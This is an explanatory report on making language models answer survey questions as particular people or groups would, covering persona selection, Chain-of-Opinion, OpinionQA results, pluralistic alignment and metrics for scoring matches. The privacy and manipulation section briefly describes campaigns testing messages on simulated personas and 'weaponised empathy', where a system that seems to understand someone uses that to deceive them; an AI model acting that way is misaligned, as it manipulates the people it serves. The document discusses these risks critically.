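# Aligning language models with human opinions through persona selection and value-belief-norm reasoning

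## What it means to match a model to human opinions

Matching a language model to human opinions means getting it to answer opinion questions as a particular person or group would. Researchers usually test this with survey questions, because surveys provide a fixed set of answers and a record of which ones real people chose. In this setting, an opinion is a person's answer to one question about one issue, while a value is a more general priority, such as security or independence, that the person applies across many issues. The work began in political science and computer science around 2022, and as of late 2026 it also has commercial uses in market research and political campaigning.

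### Models, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from Argyle, Busby and colleagues' *Out of One, Many* (2023), a model rates "home" as likely and "bananas" as unlikely after "Can you come". After "Can you eat", the ratings are reversed. In symbols, the model is a conditional probability distribution p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where each x is a token. To produce a longer text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats.

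The prompt is the text a user supplies, x₁ to xₙ₋₁ in the formula. Putting a description of a person before a survey question changes the probabilities of the possible answers, just as "eat" changes the probability of "bananas", but it doesn't change the model itself.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers first produce a base model by training it to continue text from a very large collection. They can then fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its output resembles the examples. Companies do this to turn a base model into an assistant that follows instructions (an instruction-tuned model), often using people's ratings of its answers. A researcher can also fine-tune a model on survey responses.

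### One respondent and one question

Carol is a fictitious survey respondent. She is a 61-year-old married white woman, a US citizen who lives in the South. She finished high school, her family earns between $50,000 and $75,000 a year, and she is a Protestant who goes to church every week. She calls herself a Republican and a conservative. She answers a survey question about how much the ease of buying guns legally contributes to gun violence. The options are "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all", and Carol picks "a fair amount".

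A persona is the description of Carol that a model receives so that it will answer as she would. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Opinions through Persona Selection* (Do, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) splits such descriptions into two parts. Carol's explicit persona is the list of attributes above, which covers her demographics and political ideology. Her implicit persona is a set of answers she gave to other survey questions. For example, Carol might have reported that some of the guns in her home are loaded, that she worries a little about being the victim of a mass shooting, and that she considers it essential for gun owners to warn visitors with children about guns in the house. (The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked all three questions.) These answers make "a fair amount" less surprising than it would be to someone who knew only Carol's party and might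 guess "not too much". Some of her attributes probably don't help at all, and Do and colleagues give citizenship as an example of one that is irrelevant to a gun question.

If we asked a hundred Republicans the same question, 15 might answer "a great deal", 25 "a fair amount", 35 "not too much" and 25 "not at all". Those shares are the group's response distribution. A model that answered "not too much" every time it played a Republican would give the most common answer but misdescribe 65 of the hundred. It would also be wrong about Carol. A method can be good at predicting Carol's one answer and bad at predicting her party's four percentages, or the reverse.

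### Who wants this

Do and colleagues have personal assistants in mind. An assistant that can work out its user's views can fit its help to that user. The target here is an individual, and the assistant may have a lot of past conversation to draw on.

Pollsters, marketers and campaigns are more interested in groups. The usual procedure, described in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), is to prompt a model with many personas in turn, treat each reply as one respondent's answer, and combine the replies into an estimate for the population. Argyle and colleagues named this silicon sampling. In one commercial test, the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive compared simulated answers with 9,300 human responses to 57 surveys about personal-care products. According to *Answering the persona, not the person*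 (2026), the simulation ranked the products by purchase intent at about 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer the same survey twice. Political parties are looking at simulated focus groups too. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team studied when parties can use them.

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, notes several sought-after start-ups and hundreds of research papers in the area, but remains confused about why anyone thinks it is a good idea. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, describes Pew's own trial and answers the title's question with "Not really". The simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

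Other researchers want to know whose views a model expresses by default. They ask it survey questions without assigning a persona and look for the people whose answers most resemble its own. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), a recent example, uses survey answers from groups that differ in party, education and religion to study how training shifts a model's preferences.

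### The first silicon samples

For their voting study, Argyle and colleagues took respondents from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US voters, and turned each one's details into a short first-person backstory. The details were race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics with family and friends, feelings about the flag, and state of residence (the last two were missing for 2020). The researchers then had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, complete a sentence beginning "In 2016, I voted for", or the equivalent for 2012 or 2020, and recorded the probability it gave to each major candidate.

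GPT-3's predicted vote shares were close to the respondents' actual ones. It gave Mitt Romney an average probability of 39.1% in 2012, when 40.4% of respondents voted for him. It gave Donald Trump 43.2% in 2016, when 47.7% voted for him, and 47.2% in 2020, when 41.2% did. The 2020 election took place after GPT-3's training text ended. For individual respondents, the candidate GPT-3 rated more likely matched the reported vote in 85% of cases in 2012, 87% in 2016 and 89% in 2020.

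Party labels probably account for much of the agreement in those last percentages, since the backstories included party and most Americans with a party vote for its candidate. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans in all three years, but ranged from 53% to 62% among independents, not far above chance. A question on which Republicans disagree with each other, such as Carol's, is therefore a harder test. Argyle and colleagues say that their method does not imply an ability to simulate a specific individual.

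Another of their studies came closer to using an implicit persona. They gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to 11 survey questions, some demographic and some about attitudes, and had it predict the twelfth. They then measured the association between each pair of answers using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The values for GPT-3 and for the human data differed by 0.026 on average. So the model had learned which opinions tend to go together, which is what anyone relies on to predict Carol's view of gun sales from her worry about shootings. The method appealed to social scientists partly because of its low price. A further study, in which GPT-3 listed words to describe Democrats and Republicans, cost $29 to run.

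### OpinionQA

Voting is only one behaviour, and party predicts it unusually well. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested a much wider range of questions. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys run between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from guns and privacy to family life and trust in science. Thousands of people answered each survey. Pew also recorded their personal attributes, so the researchers could calculate a response distribution for the whole sample and for each of 60 groups, defined by the same twelve attributes that make up Carol's explicit persona.

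The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They showed each model a question with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave to each letter. They then excluded the "refused" option, rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and compared the resulting distribution with the human one. Their alignment score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, and it penalises a model less for favouring answers close to those people chose than for favouring distant ones.

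Without a persona in the prompt, none of the nine models represented the US public well. Each of the 60 groups resembled the public as a whole more closely than any model did. On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. All nine models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons.

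The scores that Santurkar and colleagues report for two OpenAI models, one base and one trained further with human feedback, show what that further training did:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
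| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate degree | 0.775 | 0.716 |

The base model fits poorer and less educated people slightly better, while text-davinci-003 reverses that pattern and leans liberal. The drop in fit from the first column to the second is larger than any difference between groups within a column, and it affects liberals too, although the liberal tilt drew most of the attention. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the drop to overconfidence. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, even though people within every group disagree. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which exaggerates Democrats' views as much as it leans towards them.

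Next they tried telling the model whom to imitate. For a Republican, one prompt put a survey question about party affiliation, already answered "Republican", before the real question. A second gave the same information as a free-text answer to a biographical question, and a third told the model to pretend to be a Republican. The test covered 22 groups and 500 questions on which those groups often disagree.

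Steering helped a little. Most models moved closer to the group named in the prompt, but by roughly the same amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. After steering, text-davinci-003 scored 0.767 for Democrats and 0.748 for Republicans, while text-davinci-002, the most even-handed model, scored 0.817 and 0.812. These scores can't be compared with those in the table because they are based on different questions. Even these modest results are somewhat generous, because for each question the researchers counted whichever of the three prompts had worked best, a choice that requires already knowing how the group answered.

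Santurkar and colleagues designed OpinionQA to examine how models behave, and they advise against optimising models to score highly on it. A model that perfectly matched a group's opinions would also reproduce its prejudices, and one that readily adapted to each user's politics could increase polarisation. The dataset is also limited to multiple-choice questions in English about opinions in the United States.

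### From groups to individuals

The models of 2023 are long out of date, and their successors are clearly good at predicting the direction of differences in opinion between groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 real differences between groups in European opinion surveys. The models got the direction right about 80% of the time, counting a prediction as half right if it put a group exactly at the national figure.

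The size of the differences between groups is less settled. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), six open models played survey respondents on 59 of Pew's economic questions. The base models shrank the gaps between groups to about 70% of their true size, and the instruction-tuned ones roughly doubled them. Pew's trial also found exaggerated gaps, and *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that some answers came out as nearly universal. By contrast, *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a persona's entire demographic identity moved a model's answers by less than 2% of their error. Differences in models and prompts may explain the conflict, but a user cannot assume that a demographic label will have an effect of the right size, or much effect at all.

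Better group labels would still not be enough to determine what Carol thinks. According to Do and colleagues, Hwang and colleagues found in 2023 that people with similar demographics often hold quite different opinions, so they added each person's past answers to the prompt. But a long survey yields dozens of facts about a person, and many have nothing to do with guns. Persona selection means choosing which of these facts to put in the prompt for a given question. It is half of Chain-of-Opinion, the prompting method that Do and colleagues propose. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the phrase for an unrelated idea, that training picks out a character for an AI assistant from the many that a base model can imitate. Here, persona selection always refers to choosing facts about a real person.

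For someone who wants a model to answer as Carol would, the work runs in this order:

1. Decide what to match: Carol's own answer, the spread of answers among people like her, or the values behind them.
2. Choose a score, including whether "not too much" counts as nearly right when she said "a fair amount".
3. Settle how to put the question to the model, and whether to read off probabilities or let it write a reply.
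4. Select the facts about Carol that bear on guns and leave out the rest.
5. Choose a route from those facts to an answer. The model can answer at once, or it can first reason about her values, her beliefs and her norms (the obligations she feels to act). Other routes are to supply values that a questionnaire has measured, or to fine-tune the model on survey answers.
6. Compare the output with answers from real people that the model has not seen.

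## Deciding whether to match opinions or values

Survey answers are less stable than they look. Carol might have answered the question about gun sales differently if it had been worded another way or if there had been a shooting in her town. Her values should last longer. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, distinguish a person's values from her beliefs, meaning what she takes to be true, and cite psychological research finding that values are relatively stable over a lifetime. An opinion usually draws on both values and beliefs.

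Researchers use "opinion" and "value" loosely. Do and colleagues score Chain-of-Opinion (COO) on survey answers alone, but say that it can align machines with users' values and cultural beliefs. *Value Drifts* (2025) calls general opposition to immigration a value, and uses "stance" for the answer to one prompt, such as whether to stop all immigration. In this report, both would count as opinions because each concerns a single issue.

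### How values and opinions come apart

Suppose a pollster asks whether schools should let teachers carry guns. On this question, Carol and Ruth both care most about children's safety. Carol believes an armed teacher would stop an attacker sooner, so she says yes. Ruth believes guns in classrooms would cause accidents far more often than they would stop attackers, so she says no. Because they disagree about a fact, good evidence about accidents could change either woman's answer without changing her values.

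Len lives across the road and cares most about keeping the government out of his life. He also says no, because he sees teachers as state employees and doesn't want state employees armed around his children. Ruth and Len give the same answer but hold different values, so if the pollster next asks whether people should need a licence to buy a gun, Ruth will probably say yes and Len no. A model couldn't predict that difference from their answers about teachers alone.

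Models can differ in the same way even when their outputs match. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) scored models on whether they reached the right output and on how faithfully their decision process followed an organisation's values. In one domain, models with very different process scores were about equally accurate.

Past opinions carry information about beliefs that a list of values leaves out, so values are not simply the better target. A model given only the fact that Carol and Ruth both prize safety would have to predict the same answer for both, and it would be wrong about one of them. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that unless we know why someone prefers one option to another, we are unlikely to predict her choices among new options in ways she would endorse. For a question close to ones Carol has already answered, her opinions are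 probably the better guide. Her values should help more on an unfamiliar question, provided the model also has her beliefs right.

Opinions also go out of date faster than values. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models with survey answers from several historical periods and found that the models came closest to contemporary opinion. That is useful for now, but *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that training on people's preferences fixes them as they were when collected. The deployed model keeps following those preferences while its users change their minds.

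### Predicting Carol, speaking as Carol and answering Carol

The instruction "Answer as Carol would" can describe quite different tasks. A pollster wants to predict which option Carol will choose, and the prediction is right if she chooses it, no matter how bad her reasons are.

Carol might instead ask an assistant to write to the school board in her name. The letter should then be one she would sign. Yun and colleagues studied a similar situation. Twenty people texted a chatbot for about a month, then took part in a two-hour interview in which a model tried, among other things, to respond as they would. They accepted the imitation most readily when it matched both what they would say and how strongly they would say it. They objected when it gave too much weight to things they had happened to mention or relied on a stereotype. In one example, the model concluded that a user had not voted,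 partly because the user had complained of being bored at work on election day. Such an error matters less in a poll, where it affects one response among many, than in a letter, where it becomes a false statement over someone's signature.

By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, but their confidence is weak evidence that the model had understood their values. Its estimates agreed only moderately with their answers to a values questionnaire, overstating how much they cared about self-direction and understating how much they cared about tradition.

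The third job is to answer Carol well. If she asks whether she can safely leave a loaded gun in the house when her grandchildren visit, a prediction of her opinion is useless to her and perhaps dangerous. She needs facts she may not have, applied to what she cares about. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that people's preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful, or adapted to bad circumstances. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that admits its uncertainty about what she wants and sometimes gives her values more weight than her immediate request. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best.

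### What one study of country prompts found

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models respond differently to these framings. The framing shouldn't change the answer to a factual question. Whether a model plays a 20-year-old American woman, advises her or makes a prediction about her, it should conclude that she is old enough to drive. Questions of value have no such check, so the researchers compared the models with people.

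They took 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and moral attitudes, and put them to four models for 13 countries, in languages in which the survey had interviewed people there. One version had no country cue beyond the language. The other three added a line, which in English read "I am from Egypt", "Answer as if you are from Egypt" or "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?", with the country's name changed as needed. The score for each answer was

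improvement = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

where H is the response distribution of people in that country, B is the model's ordinary answer in English, R is its answer to the new prompt, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. (For the language-only prompt, H covers everyone interviewed in that language.) A positive score means that the prompt moved the model closer to people's answers.

| Model | Language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | "How would someone…" |
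|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a forecast worked best for three of the models and made no real difference for Claude. It beat role-play in all 13 countries for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in 7 for Claude. Gemini scored highest, but it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecasting questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. Like all the other prompts, the forecasting prompts told the model to pick the option closest to "your view" if it was unsure, which is an odd instruction for a forecast and may have made the forecasts less accurate.

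The improvements look small. GPT-5.4's average distance from human answers fell from 0.343 to 0.270 when it forecast. But each prompt produced a single answer, which limits how close a model can get to a divided public. For the hundred Republicans in the earlier example, even the best single answer, "not too much", would be about 0.27 away on this scale. The study therefore shows which framing yields a more typical answer for a country, but little about whether the models can predict how divided the country is.

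The gains from forecasting were uneven. It improved GPT-5.4's score by 0.187 on questions about religion and science. Trust in institutions was harder to forecast, and GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. Three of the four models had their best results for Jordan, while all four had weak results for Britain, Canada and the United States. Qwen's forecasts for those three countries were further from people's answers than its ordinary English answers were. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, familiar contrasts between cultures better than small ones. If so, models may also struggle to tell Carol from Ruth.

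The "I am from" prompt raises a different problem, because a user who mentions her country hasn't asked the model to agree with her compatriots. The models' answers still shifted by 0.150 to 0.169 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.105 to 0.137 when only the language changed. Some of that shift may be welcome, but an Egyptian woman who asks about women's careers and gets the majority Egyptian view hasn't necessarily been given good advice. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on this and call their benchmark "descriptive rather than normative". The score measures prediction under every framing, so we can't tell from the table which prompt answers a user well.

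### Why copy a population's views at all?

Santurkar and colleagues warn that a model matching a group perfectly would reproduce its prejudices. This is one case of a more general objection. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that we cannot work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because they could be mistaken. More data doesn't help, since the majority can be wrong even when a survey measures its opinions perfectly.

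Gabriel lists six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and values. Survey opinions aren't on the list, but they are closest to revealed preferences, and Gabriel's objections to those mostly apply. People want things that harm them, and they have preferences about how others should live, some of which are malicious. People may also learn to want less when they have had little, so a poor district's satisfaction with its clinic doesn't show that the clinic is good.

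Matching people's values instead of their opinions is open to the same objection, because "values" has two meanings here. In Gabriel's list, a system aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Psychologists measure whatever a person in fact considers important, and a population can be as wrong about that as about anything else. Giving a model Len's values may improve its predictions of his answers to new questions, but it doesn't make the model more ethical.

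Gabriel argues that even if developers found the true morality, they couldn't expect to persuade everyone else, and installing it anyway would impose one group's values on the rest. He therefore looks for principles that people with different moral views could fairly accept. One candidate is human rights, which some people support because they think life is sacred, others as a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have tended to reduce harm. Like Ruth and Len, these people agree for different reasons, but here the differences don't matter because agreement on the principle is enough.

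Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against aligning AI with preferences, even a single person's. A preference only ranks two options. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and the ranking can change with context, new information or other people's influence. Preferences are therefore evidence of what someone values and should not themselves be the goal. Combining many people's preferences adds another problem. If most of the people who rate a model's outputs don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, a model trained on the majority's ratings will almost certainly cause harm, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from among those the harm affects most. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected have negotiated.

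One objection to this proposal is that Carol and Ruth may disagree about what a good assistant should say about guns, just as they disagree about guns. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people can agree on standards for a role more easily than on a ranking of all outcomes, and that where a system hardly affects anyone else, each person can use her own standards. That seems right for a personal assistant, but less so for a tool that writes campaign messages, which are meant to affect other people. Their proposal also requires finding out which standards people would accept, and one way is to ask them. Opinion data would then inform the standards without determining every answer.

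*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to reflect disagreement among people. A model with distributional pluralism matches the response distribution of a chosen population. A model with steerable pluralism faithfully takes on whatever perspective the user specifies, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as steerable pluralism. A model with Overton pluralism gives all the reasonable answers in one response. Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.

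These fit the three jobs fairly well. A pollster who wants a group's percentages needs the distributional kind, speaking as Carol needs the steerable kind, and Sorensen and colleagues recommend the Overton kind for advice. A distributional model repeats common opinions more often, even when they are harmful. A steerable model may turn a broad label into a stereotype, and someone has to decide which perspectives are off limits. An Overton model needs someone to decide which views are reasonable, and it can give a fringe view undue weight. One model may not be able to do all of this at once. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) pursues the first kind but acknowledges that the others may be equally valuable in other settings.

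The same behaviour can therefore be a fault in one job and acceptable in another. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that when people split about evenly over what to do, many models nearly always chose the same side. A survey simulated with such a model would miss the split. But the paper does not argue that an assistant should draw its advice from the population's distribution. It would be strange for an assistant to recommend locking up a gun to only 60% of those who ask because 60% of the public favours it.

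Copying a population's views needs little moral defence when the goal is forecasting. A pollster who reports that most of a town opposes a new mosque hasn't endorsed the opposition, and the report may help people who want to change those views. Forecasts can also be checked against the answers real people gave, whereas no comparable record exists of what a good assistant would have said. And a developer in California who matches recorded answers doesn't have to decide what Egyptians ought to think about women's careers, which is the kind of imposition that worries Gabriel.

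Developers still have to decide whose answers to match, on which questions and from which year. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population would be for a general product such as ChatGPT. A model can also score well without knowing what a population thinks. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compared an open model's estimates of how people would answer with survey results from 66 countries and regions. When the prompt named no country, the estimates matched Mongolia's results second most closely, because Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options and a near-even guess fits them.

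Matching opinions is a sound goal when a model predicts what people think, and a reasonable part of speaking for someone who has asked it to. The arguments for matching are much weaker when the model gives advice, because the person asking wants to know what to do, and her own views or her neighbours' may be mistaken.

### Echo chambers, privacy and manipulation

Do and colleagues name several ways their method could do harm. One is that a model that has learned a user's opinions may repeat them back and harden them. They propose showing the personalised answer next to those of the user's demographic or ideological group, and encouraging users to reflect on their earlier views. For Carol, the group would be other conservatives or other Republicans, whose agreement could easily make her more certain. The display would do more good if it showed how much members of her group disagree with each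 other, or what Ruth's side thinks and why. None of COO's four steps produces such a display, and the experiments measured how well models predict and reason about people, not how the output affects anyone.

Their second concern is that users may not know how far a system has personalised what they see. The remedy is to let users adjust the facts and past opinions that the system draws on. This control is worth having, but it offers less protection than it seems to. When Do and colleagues withheld demographics and ideology, the accuracy of COO with ChatGPT fell only from 52.66% to 51.66%, because past answers carried most of the same information. They present this as a strength of the method, which it is for a pollster, but it also means that Carol would hide very little by deleting her party from her profile. Control also works against the first remedy, since Do and colleagues expect it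 to bring the output closer to the user's existing values and preferences.

Settings of this kind protect only users, and Carol may not be one. A campaign could build a persona of her from survey answers or purchased data and test messages on it without her knowledge. Do and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their method to manipulate opinion and that "there is no way to prevent this type of misuse". Yun and colleagues also worry about what they call weaponised empathy, in which a system that seems to understand someone uses that impression to deceive or misdirect them.

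Do and colleagues recommend ethical guidelines, oversight, and audits of what the models generate. Audits might catch hateful or false content, but they would probably miss a polite, accurate message to Carol that the campaign chose because it moved her simulated persona more than 99 other messages did. Preventing that would take rules about who may build a persona of someone and for what purpose. Do and colleagues leave the guidelines to developers and practitioners, who in this case include the people running the campaign.

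## Scoring a match with human answers

Researchers use one set of formulas to score predictions about individuals such as Carol and another to score predictions about populations. A population score hardly changes if the model mixes up Carol and her neighbour, provided the errors cancel out.

### Scores for individuals

Accuracy is the share of answers that the model predicts exactly:

accuracy = (predictions that equal the person's answer) / (all predictions)

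Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, also report collapsed accuracy, which merges the options into two classes before checking the prediction. "Very likely" and "somewhat likely" become "likely", while "not too likely" and "not at all likely" become "unlikely". Do and colleagues adopted both measures for Chain-of-Opinion (COO).

Carol answered "a fair amount" to the question about gun sales. Merging groups that answer with "a great deal", so a prediction of "a great deal" now counts as right. A prediction of "not too much" still counts as wrong, although it is also one step from her answer. Merging also raises the success rate of blind guessing from 25% to 50%, so a collapsed score always looks better than an exact one. With ChatGPT, COO scores 52.66% exact and 72.75% collapsed on the same predictions.

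Comparing exact and collapsed accuracy can show where a model improved. When Hwang and colleagues cut the past opinions in the prompt from as many as 16 to the eight most similar to the question, exact accuracy rose from 51% to 54%, while collapsed accuracy rose only from 69% to 70%. The shorter list mostly helped the model choose between neighbouring options.

Other scores give partial credit for a near miss. Mean absolute error is the average number of steps between prediction and answer. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) turns it into a different kind of "accuracy":

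1 − (mean absolute error) / (range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, this score is 0.833, while exact accuracy is 0. A model could therefore be called "83% accurate" without ever predicting a person's exact answer.

Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others also get higher predictions. It ignores a constant shift, so a model that puts everyone one step too high can still have a perfect correlation. Weighted kappa does penalise such a shift:

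κ = 1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared error if predictions and people were paired at random)

A kappa of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random pairing. Widely spread predictions can raise kappa even when the errors don't shrink. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 people in the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running academic survey of US adults, using six personal attributes of each person. On whether vaccines are safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest kappa (0.32) but also the largest mean absolute error, 0.97 of a step on a five-point scale. It predicted that 34% of people would disagree that vaccines are safe, when 4% did. Its average error was 0.60 of a step for Democrats and 1.62 for Republicans, so the overall figure would be a poor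 guide to how well it predicts Carol.

### Scores for populations

A population score compares two lists of answer shares, p for the people and q for the model. For the hundred Republicans described earlier, p = (0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.25), in order from "a great deal" to "not at all". If a model answers "not too much" for all of them, q = (0, 0, 1, 0).

Total variation is half the sum of the differences:

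TV = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here it is ½ (0.15 + 0.25 + 0.65 + 0.25) = 0.65, which means 65 of the hundred simulated answers would have to change to make the shares match.

Jensen-Shannon distance compares each list with the average of the two, m = ½(p + q):

JSD = √[ ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ) ]

The two sums come to 0.32 and 0.57, their average is 0.44, and the square root is 0.67. Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. Applied directly to p and q, that divergence has no upper limit and changes if p and q are swapped. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) uses the Jensen-Shannon version because it is symmetric and stays between 0 and 1. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) subtracts the Jensen-Shannon value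 from 1 to score how closely a model's answers match those from each of many countries.

The Wasserstein distance takes account of the order of the options. Let Pₖ be the share of people who chose option k or any option before it, and Qₖ the same for the model. With N options,

W = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, for k from 1 to N − 1

For the hundred Republicans the running totals are 0.15, 0.40 and 0.75, and for the model they are 0, 0 and 1. The differences add up to 0.80, which means that the simulated answers would have to move 0.8 of a step on average. Santurkar and colleagues divide by the largest possible distance and subtract from 1. Their representativeness score for OpinionQA is the average over all questions of

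1 − W / (N − 1)

which here gives 1 − 0.80/3 = 0.733. The table adds three other predictions for the same question.

| Predicted shares (%) | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein | 1 − W/(N − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 0 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.733 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.933 |
| 5, 35, 35, 25 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.967 |
| 5, 25, 35, 35 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.900 |

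The bottom two predictions both move ten people out of "a great deal", one to the adjacent answer, "a fair amount", and the other to "not at all", at the far end of the scale. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon distance are the same for both predictions, while the Wasserstein distance is three times larger for the second.

That makes Wasserstein the better choice for ordered options, if we accept that every step is the same size. It makes no sense for news sources or religions, which have no natural order. Options such as "neither" are also hard to place in an order. When one comes last in the list, Santurkar and colleagues place it at the average position of the others. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distances instead of choosing between them.

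Giving every answer an equal share scores 0.933 in the table, without using any knowledge of Republicans or guns. Whether a representativeness score of 0.8 or 0.9 is good therefore depends on what equal shares would score on the same questions.

### Why the two kinds of score conflict

Suppose 60 of 100 people support a gun-licensing law and 40 oppose it. A model is given those shares but no information that distinguishes supporters from opponents. If it always answers "support", it is right 60% of the time, but its simulated population is split 100/0. If it instead answers at random, saying "support" 60% of the time, its expected accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, but its shares match the real ones apart from random variation.

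On the four-option gun question, always giving the most common answer would score 35%, and guessing each option in proportion to how often people chose it would score 27%. Predicting individuals conflicts with matching the population because the model doesn't know enough about each person, and the conflict disappears if it can predict everyone correctly. Otherwise, a researcher can ask the model how likely each person is to choose each option, then use the likeliest option to predict that person's answer and average the probabilities across people to estimate the population's answers.

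Population scores compare answers one question at a time, so they don't measure how a simulated person's answers relate to one another. A model that guessed at random in proportion to the human answers would match every question in a survey, even though each simulated person's answers would be unrelated.

The conflict appears in real data. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) calculates that a model that always put all its probability on a group's true most common answer would have an average total variation of 0.712, about twice the 0.363 from giving every answer an equal share. *RADIUS* (2026) gives an example in which people and the simulator agree on the most popular option, but the total variation is 0.51 because the simulator concentrates its answers on too few options.

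Naming a poll's winner is also a different skill from estimating its vote shares. *MindVote* (Mao, Tao and Wang, 2025) tested models on 3,918 social media polls from Reddit and Weibo. OpenAI's o3 estimated the vote shares best, scoring 0.892 on a Wasserstein-based scale against 0.880 for GPT-4o, but it named the winning option in only 58% of polls, compared with 71% for GPT-4o.

Changing the prompt can improve one score and worsen the other. When Huang and Lee rewrote a casual prompt as a formal survey record, Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa for confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety rose by 0.078, but its Wasserstein distance from the real distribution grew by 0.038. Checking kappa alone would have missed this. The same rewrite moved the other two models closer to the real distribution, and most of the prompt changes in the study improved both scores or left one about the same.

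COO's main results, accuracy and collapsed accuracy, measure how often a model picks a person's own answer, not whether a simulated set of Republicans would divide 15, 25, 35 and 25 percent across the options. COO may not reproduce such a split, because its last step keeps only the most frequent of several answers. This tends to improve accuracy but discards the variation that a population estimate needs. The test set has 25 people per topic, too few to check any question's distribution precisely. COO's 52.66% also isn't comparable with a representativeness score, even though both come from OpinionQA.

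### The noise ceiling

A model can't get a perfect score because people don't always repeat their own answers. In the late 1950s, political scientists asked a panel of American voters the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side twice, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. One explanation is that some people had firm opinions and the rest answered at random. If 6 of the 20 had firm opinions, 7 of the other 14 would match by chance, which makes 13. Vague questions could produce some of the same instability. In either case, knowing more about the people who answered at random would not help predict their answers.

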